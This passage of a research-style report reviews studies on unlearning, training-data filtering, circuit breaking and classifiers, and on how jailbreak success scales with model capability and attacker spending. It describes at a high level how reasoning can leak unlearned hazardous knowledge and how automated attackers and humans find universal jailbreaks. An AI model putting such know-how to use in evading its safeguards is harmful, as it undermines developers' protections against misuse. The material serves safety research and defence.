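Reasoning can improve a model's answers even when it involves no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Most of the questions asked for a single fact. The models had no search tools, so their knowledge had to come from their weights.

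The researchers let each model answer every question 100 times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers would be right. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of being right, this is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model that gives the right answer only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of giving it at least once in 100 attempts. A model with no chance of producing it stays at zero. Many attempts therefore reveal facts that a model has stored but rarely states. (They are less useful to a person who doesn't know which of the 100 answers is right.)

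Reasoning raised this measure for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. But it helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones. There were few complex questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the benefit didn't come mainly from breaking problems into steps.

Some of the benefit came from having more time to compute. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with a meaningless phrase, repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Greenblatt similarly found that meaningless filler after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones.

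Recalling related facts also helped. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and supplied the facts from that list, except the one that gave the answer. The model again named Birendra, but it failed when they supplied filler of the same length instead.

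The names of the first nine kings don't imply the name of the tenth. Listing them must have helped the model retrieve a name that was already in its weights. A model that had never read about Birendra could list the other nine and still have no way to work out his name. So this kind of reasoning threatens unlearning, which often leaves the knowledge in place, much more than it threatens filtering.

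The gains were larger for less capable models, apparently because stronger models could already recall more without reasoning. If reasoning mainly helped knowledgeable models derive new facts, one would expect the stronger models to have gained more.

Reasoning from memory also goes wrong easily. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the model's reasoning were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between different attempts at the same question. A model that needed a long derivation to recover a removed fact would have many chances to make such mistakes, and little in its memory to check the result against.

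Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied the unlearning method RMU to reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. The models' final answers suggested that they had lost the hazardous knowledge, but the reasoning traces they wrote before answering sometimes still contained it. For one 8-billion-parameter model, another language model judged that 19.7% of traces revealed relevant information by adding related knowledge, correctly ruling out a wrong option or pointing towards the right answer.

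In some of those traces, the model may really be deriving something. A model that knows ordinary biology can sometimes rule out a wrong option without knowing the specialist answer, and that would have counted as a leak. We can't tell how much of the 19.7% this explains without the same count for a model that never learned the material. Given what relearning tests have found, suppressed recall seems the likelier explanation for most of the traces.

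Making the model skip its reasoning, or discouraging the words it uses when it reconsiders, did not reliably remove the sensitive content. Wang and colleagues had more success with a version of RMU that also scrambles the model's activations on reasoning about the domain to be forgotten, while training it on other worked reasoning to protect its general ability. They needed this extra training because ordinary RMU had made one of the models noticeably worse at mathematics and science problems.

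Neither study shows or rules out that a model can infer what its training data left out, because the models in both were trained on text about the subjects in question. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were not, but they also had no training in extended reasoning.

### When the document is in the prompt

A model doesn't need to infer a missing concept if a user defines it in the prompt, under its own name or a different one, as in the tiger example from Shumailov and colleagues.

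Their remedy is to check a model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. They doubt that such checks can be complete, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context. A developer could also explicitly teach the model that some knowledge is off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

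This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it holds only if the model has kept enough background knowledge to understand the definition. "A big striped cat" is enough for a model that knows about cats and stripes, but a model that knows neither needs a much longer explanation, which the user must be able to supply.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP texts and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights without affecting the models' ability to use them when given the text.

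Adding a defence called circuit breaking made filtered models less likely to answer correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking trains a model so that text from the forget domain produces internal activations pointing in an unrelated direction, while activations on other text stay the same. A version that also trains against deliberate interference with the activations worked too. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model and circuit breaking interferes with the model's ability to use it from the prompt.

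None of the defences, including the combination, worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts. The relearning tests gave reason to expect this, because circuit breaking is a form of suppression. A company that controls access to its model may still find the combination useful, but anyone with an open-weight model can undo the part that interferes with reading.

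O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the hazardous topic to the training data, hoping to keep the filtered models ignorant for longer. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the documents often raised the models' scores on the topic. The researchers suspect that training on text that resembled biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the tests.

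A company that hosts its own model can even benefit from the model's ability to read about topics missing from its training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give trusted users access to a database of dual-use material and withhold it from everyone else. The model would then be useful to a vaccine researcher without having the same knowledge in every other conversation.

The abstract test supports the access position, but it is an easy test of look-up. Each passage contained the answer, and the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the passage. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text it is given, but not how much the model would help someone who had the same document and couldn't understand it.

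Weaker hints are harder for models to use. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of their documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. It did worse on every task than it had with fine-tuning, and it essentially failed the city, coin and parity tasks. They didn't let it reason in writing, and GPT-4 did better in early trials, so a current model that can reason at length would probably do much better.

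### Search tools and the value of background knowledge

A model with a search tool can look up a document that was left out of its training. To find and use it, the model has to work out what to search for, recognise which results are relevant, and understand and combine them. It may also have to notice that one of them is wrong.

Models combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables that listed the possible facts for each step of a question. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones, still without written reasoning. Working from memory, it had done worse than Opus 4, which answered 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step questions correctly. The tables reduced the task to matching entries, so the result is weak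 evidence about understanding, but it shows how much of the difficulty had come from retrieving facts from the weights.

Smaller models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models with up to 8 billion parameters a few short sentences, such as that Ann was born in 1987 and Bob in the same year as Ann, and asked for Bob's year of birth. None reliably beat guessing when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The best scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between. The models had only their initial training, with no later training in reasoning.

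Broad knowledge most plausibly matters when a model has to understand material that its training left out. Suppose a filter removes everything about knitting socks but leaves the rest of knitting. A sock pattern is mostly abbreviations, and following one requires knowing how to cast on, decrease and pick up stitches. A model that knew knitting in general could explain the pattern line by line to a beginner, even if it had seen no sock patterns in training, whereas a model that knew nothing about knitting could only repeat the abbreviations.

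A modest increase in a model's breadth of knowledge could greatly increase the number of specialist documents it can use without further help. If a document assumes $m$ background facts, and a model knows each with an independent probability $b$, the chance that it knows all of them is $b^m$. For a document that assumes 20 facts, a model that knows 90% of such facts has a 12% chance of knowing them all, and one that knows 99% has an 82% chance. These numbers are invented, and a model with a search tool can look up whatever it is missing.

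Narrow filtering does almost nothing to prevent this, because it aims to preserve this kind of background. The extra general biology that protected O'Brien and colleagues' models from collateral damage would also help them read a specialist paper. This is the many-routes position's most credible link between breadth and risk, although it depends on an outside document rather than deduction from memory. It remains an inference from how reading works. O'Brien and colleagues gave every model passages that needed little background, so their results can't show whether a broader model would have got more out of a difficult one.

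The value of filtering the training data of a model with search tools therefore depends on whether the hazardous details are available online. When they are scarce or unpublished, the model can't easily look them up, so the filter still protects. But developers collect much of their training text from the web, and a search tool may well find the documents that a filter removed from that text.

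## Are more capable models easier to jailbreak?

Jailbreaks address only part of this report's question, because they extract knowledge that is still in a model's weights. Their success rate measures how often attacks get past the model's refusals, not whether the model could rebuild knowledge it no longer has. Broader knowledge mainly affects how much an attacker gains from the model's answer.

Greater capability could make a model easier or harder to jailbreak. A model learns language from a huge amount of text but learns to refuse from far fewer examples. A more capable model can understand more unusual inputs, including some that its safety training never covered. But it should also learn more from the same safety training and be better at recognising a user's intent. Studies have found signs of both effects, with larger models generally harder for human testers to jailbreak but more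 vulnerable to certain attacks.

### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tried to separate the effect of model size from that of safety training. Most of their models did simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and an attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even very small models can do these tasks, so the researchers could compare models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

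Before safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack almost always worked against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when the task was detecting spam, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a third task, size made no apparent difference.

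The researchers then used adversarial training, which means attacking a model and training it on the results to make it more resistant. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computing power overall because each round used more. They also kept more of their protection when the attack changed slightly, though no model held up well against a bigger change.

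Only one of the tests involved refusing harmful questions. In that test, larger versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were consistently harder to jailbreak. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already had safety training, and larger models learn more from it.

Attackers can spend more computing power too. Let $D$ be what the defender spends on adversarial training and $A$ what an attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the results on the spam task roughly follow

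$$A \propto D^s, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, doubling $D$ would raise $A$ by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would more than offset the added defense. Attackers had this advantage at every size tested, but it shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, a large enough model would cost more to attack than to defend. This prediction extrapolates a long way, from spam filters to chatbots, and assumes that the developer keeps up the adversarial training.

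### The gap between attacker and target

A model that resists today's attackers may not resist next year's. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this by having language models red-team (test by attacking) one another. They removed the attackers' own refusals, then tried more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, with 29 targets in all. The attackers used four automated methods that imitate human testers. For each pairing, the researchers took the most successful method and recorded the share of 50 harmful requests on which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked.

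They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For each target, they then fitted the attack success rate $q$ with

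$$\operatorname{logit}(q) = k\delta + b.$$

Jailbreak success follows an S-shaped curve as the capability gap between attacker and target changes. It is high when the attacker is much more capable than the target, and falls quickly once the target is the more capable of the two.

More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. The correlation between a model's exam score and its average success as an attacker was above 0.84. A single curve based on the target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable targets were to the best attack, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than expected from their exam scores. Three were versions of Llama 2, which is known for also refusing harmless requests, and the fourth had apparently had adversarial training. A developer can evidently make a fairly weak model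 hard to break, though this may make it annoying to use.

The curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also came close to predicting the results for more capable reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which had played no part in the fit. Panfilov and colleagues therefore used the median curve ($k = 1.73$, $b = -0.79$) to forecast how human testers would fare against future models, treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The formula gives these success rates:

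| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Forecast success for a human tester |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | +1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

The direction of this forecast is more believable than the numbers. The last two rows differ by only four points on the exam, yet the forecast falls by a factor of about 16. An exam score is a crude measure of jailbreaking skill. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people reuse what they learn from one successful attack, which the automated attackers didn't do. A better attack method would also shift the whole curve.

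The forecast also assumes that the attacker's capability stays fixed, but real attackers can use AI models. By December 2025, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to figures cited in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If the lag stays about that long, the capability gap between the best freely available attacker model and the best target model may not keep growing. Any older system still in use also becomes easier to jailbreak as attacker models improve.

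An attacking model's success was more closely related to its scores in social sciences, including psychology, than to its scores in science and engineering. The difference was modest, because stronger models score higher in nearly every subject. Still, it suggests that overcoming a refusal depends more on persuasion than on technical knowledge.

### What testers have found in leading systems

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies distinguishes these from one-off bad answers because they let a user consistently get accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project would need. By December 2025, the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

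But jailbreaking had come to require much more effort. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The Institute links this progress to better safety training, extra monitoring and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks.

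The Institute found little sign that capability itself makes models more robust to attack. Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, it compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 83% that Panfilov and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different things. Panfilov and colleagues included targets as small as 1 billion parameters, gave them all the same safety instructions and left out the four that didn't fit. Capability will look more important in that comparison than in one between fairly capable models whose developers have put very different amounts of work into safety. The human attackers in the competition may also have been stronger than the model attackers.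 The Institute's result is probably the better guide for someone choosing between today's leading systems.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI published a more direct comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in July 2026. It ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Developing an attack that worked across every domain tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

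All four were leading models from large companies, so capability seems unlikely to be the main reason for a difference of more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI credits the two strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, also worked on the study by Howe and colleagues. He had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defending against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution.

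But $14,000 is the cost of one kind of search, and experts can do better. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to an account of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. In February 2026, the Institute had also announced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. The best defences have become much more expensive to defeat, but there is no good evidence that any leading system is impossible to break.

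### Refusals and classifiers

Most of these tests attack a whole system, which may include classifiers and other monitoring as well as the model's own refusals. A system can therefore become more robust without any change in the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model with its production safeguards switched off. When Astra came out in September 2026, it was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, and it was also more robust than its predecessors. It refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's account of its release preparations.

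Comparisons of this kind can overstate the newer model's improvement. According to the system card, OpenAI had attacker models write its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so one would expect those models to do badly. The system card also contains better evidence of improvement. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, and Astra also improved against unfamiliar attackers that could adapt over a long conversation.

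OpenAI credits new training methods. Astra's greater capability may have helped it learn from them, as the results from Howe and colleagues suggest, but capability and training changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Astra still shows that more capable models aren't necessarily easier to jailbreak.

A model's own refusals are often not enough, even for plain requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems on the same test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining the model's refusals with safeguards outside the model.

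Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much those outer safeguards can do. They are the same underlying model, with the same knowledge and skills in the weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards only to a small number of trusted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

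Classifiers, which Jerry Wei preferred to filtering, are usually smaller than the models they protect. If the model can interpret an unusual input that the classifier can't, a harmful exchange may go unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this could make a more capable system easier to attack. Developers can improve the classifier or make it stricter, but a stricter classifier blocks more legitimate work.

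### What the attacker gets

Researchers often count a jailbreak as successful under rules that have little to do with danger. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used two measures on a large collection of models. The simpler one counted any reply of at least ten characters that contained none of 30 refusal phrases. By that rule, a model that answered a dangerous question with a pancake recipe would have been jailbroken. (The other measure relied on a language model's judgement, and the two ranked the models similarly.)

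Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier research in which weak models often failed to produce harmful answers because they weren't able to. Such a model may look robust on a test that requires a harmful answer, when it only lacks the knowledge to give one. If more capable models seem easier to jailbreak, part of the reason could be that they are better able to answer.

The UK AI Security Institute likewise cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Models' accuracy and their usefulness to novices have both improved. The Institute first saw models write workable protocols for complex laboratory procedures in late 2024. Before then, even a jailbreak that always succeeded would not have produced a workable protocol in those tests. In a later study, people without a scientific background had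 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol if they used leading models instead of the internet alone.

A rough way to combine the two is

$$\text{expected gain per attempt} = \text{chance of success} \times \text{usefulness of the answer}.$$

In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, 41% of attempts got past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals, almost five times the 8.5% that got past Astra's. An attacker would still gain more per attempt from Astra if its successful answers were more than five times as useful as Sol's. Nobody has a reliable scale for usefulness, but such a difference is plausible because Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

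Jailbreaking a very capable model sometimes yields almost nothing that wasn't already available from other models. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify some software flaws. Anthropic suspended access to both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable 5 with other models, because that comparison shows how much the jailbreak added.

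Anthropic later proposed a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that makes this distinction. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and separately scores how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever the others are. Anthropic gives the example of a model finding a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could have found the flaw, but it would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects it.

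By this standard, the most worrying jailbreaks are those of the most capable models, because these models can give help that isn't available elsewhere. Broad knowledge probably makes that help more useful, much as it helps a model explain a difficult document. But the jailbreak tests don't vary breadth of knowledge separately from other abilities, so they can't show how much of the added usefulness comes from it.

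The findings give qualified support to the access position. More capable models aren't reliably easier to jailbreak, and developers who control access to their models can make jailbreaking much harder by building strong defences. They have to keep improving those defences, because attackers improve too and each successful jailbreak may be more useful to them. The position is much weaker for open-weight models, where filtering has a clear advantage because users can remove both refusals and classifiers. The findings give little support to the many-routes position, because direct recall isn't an indirect route.
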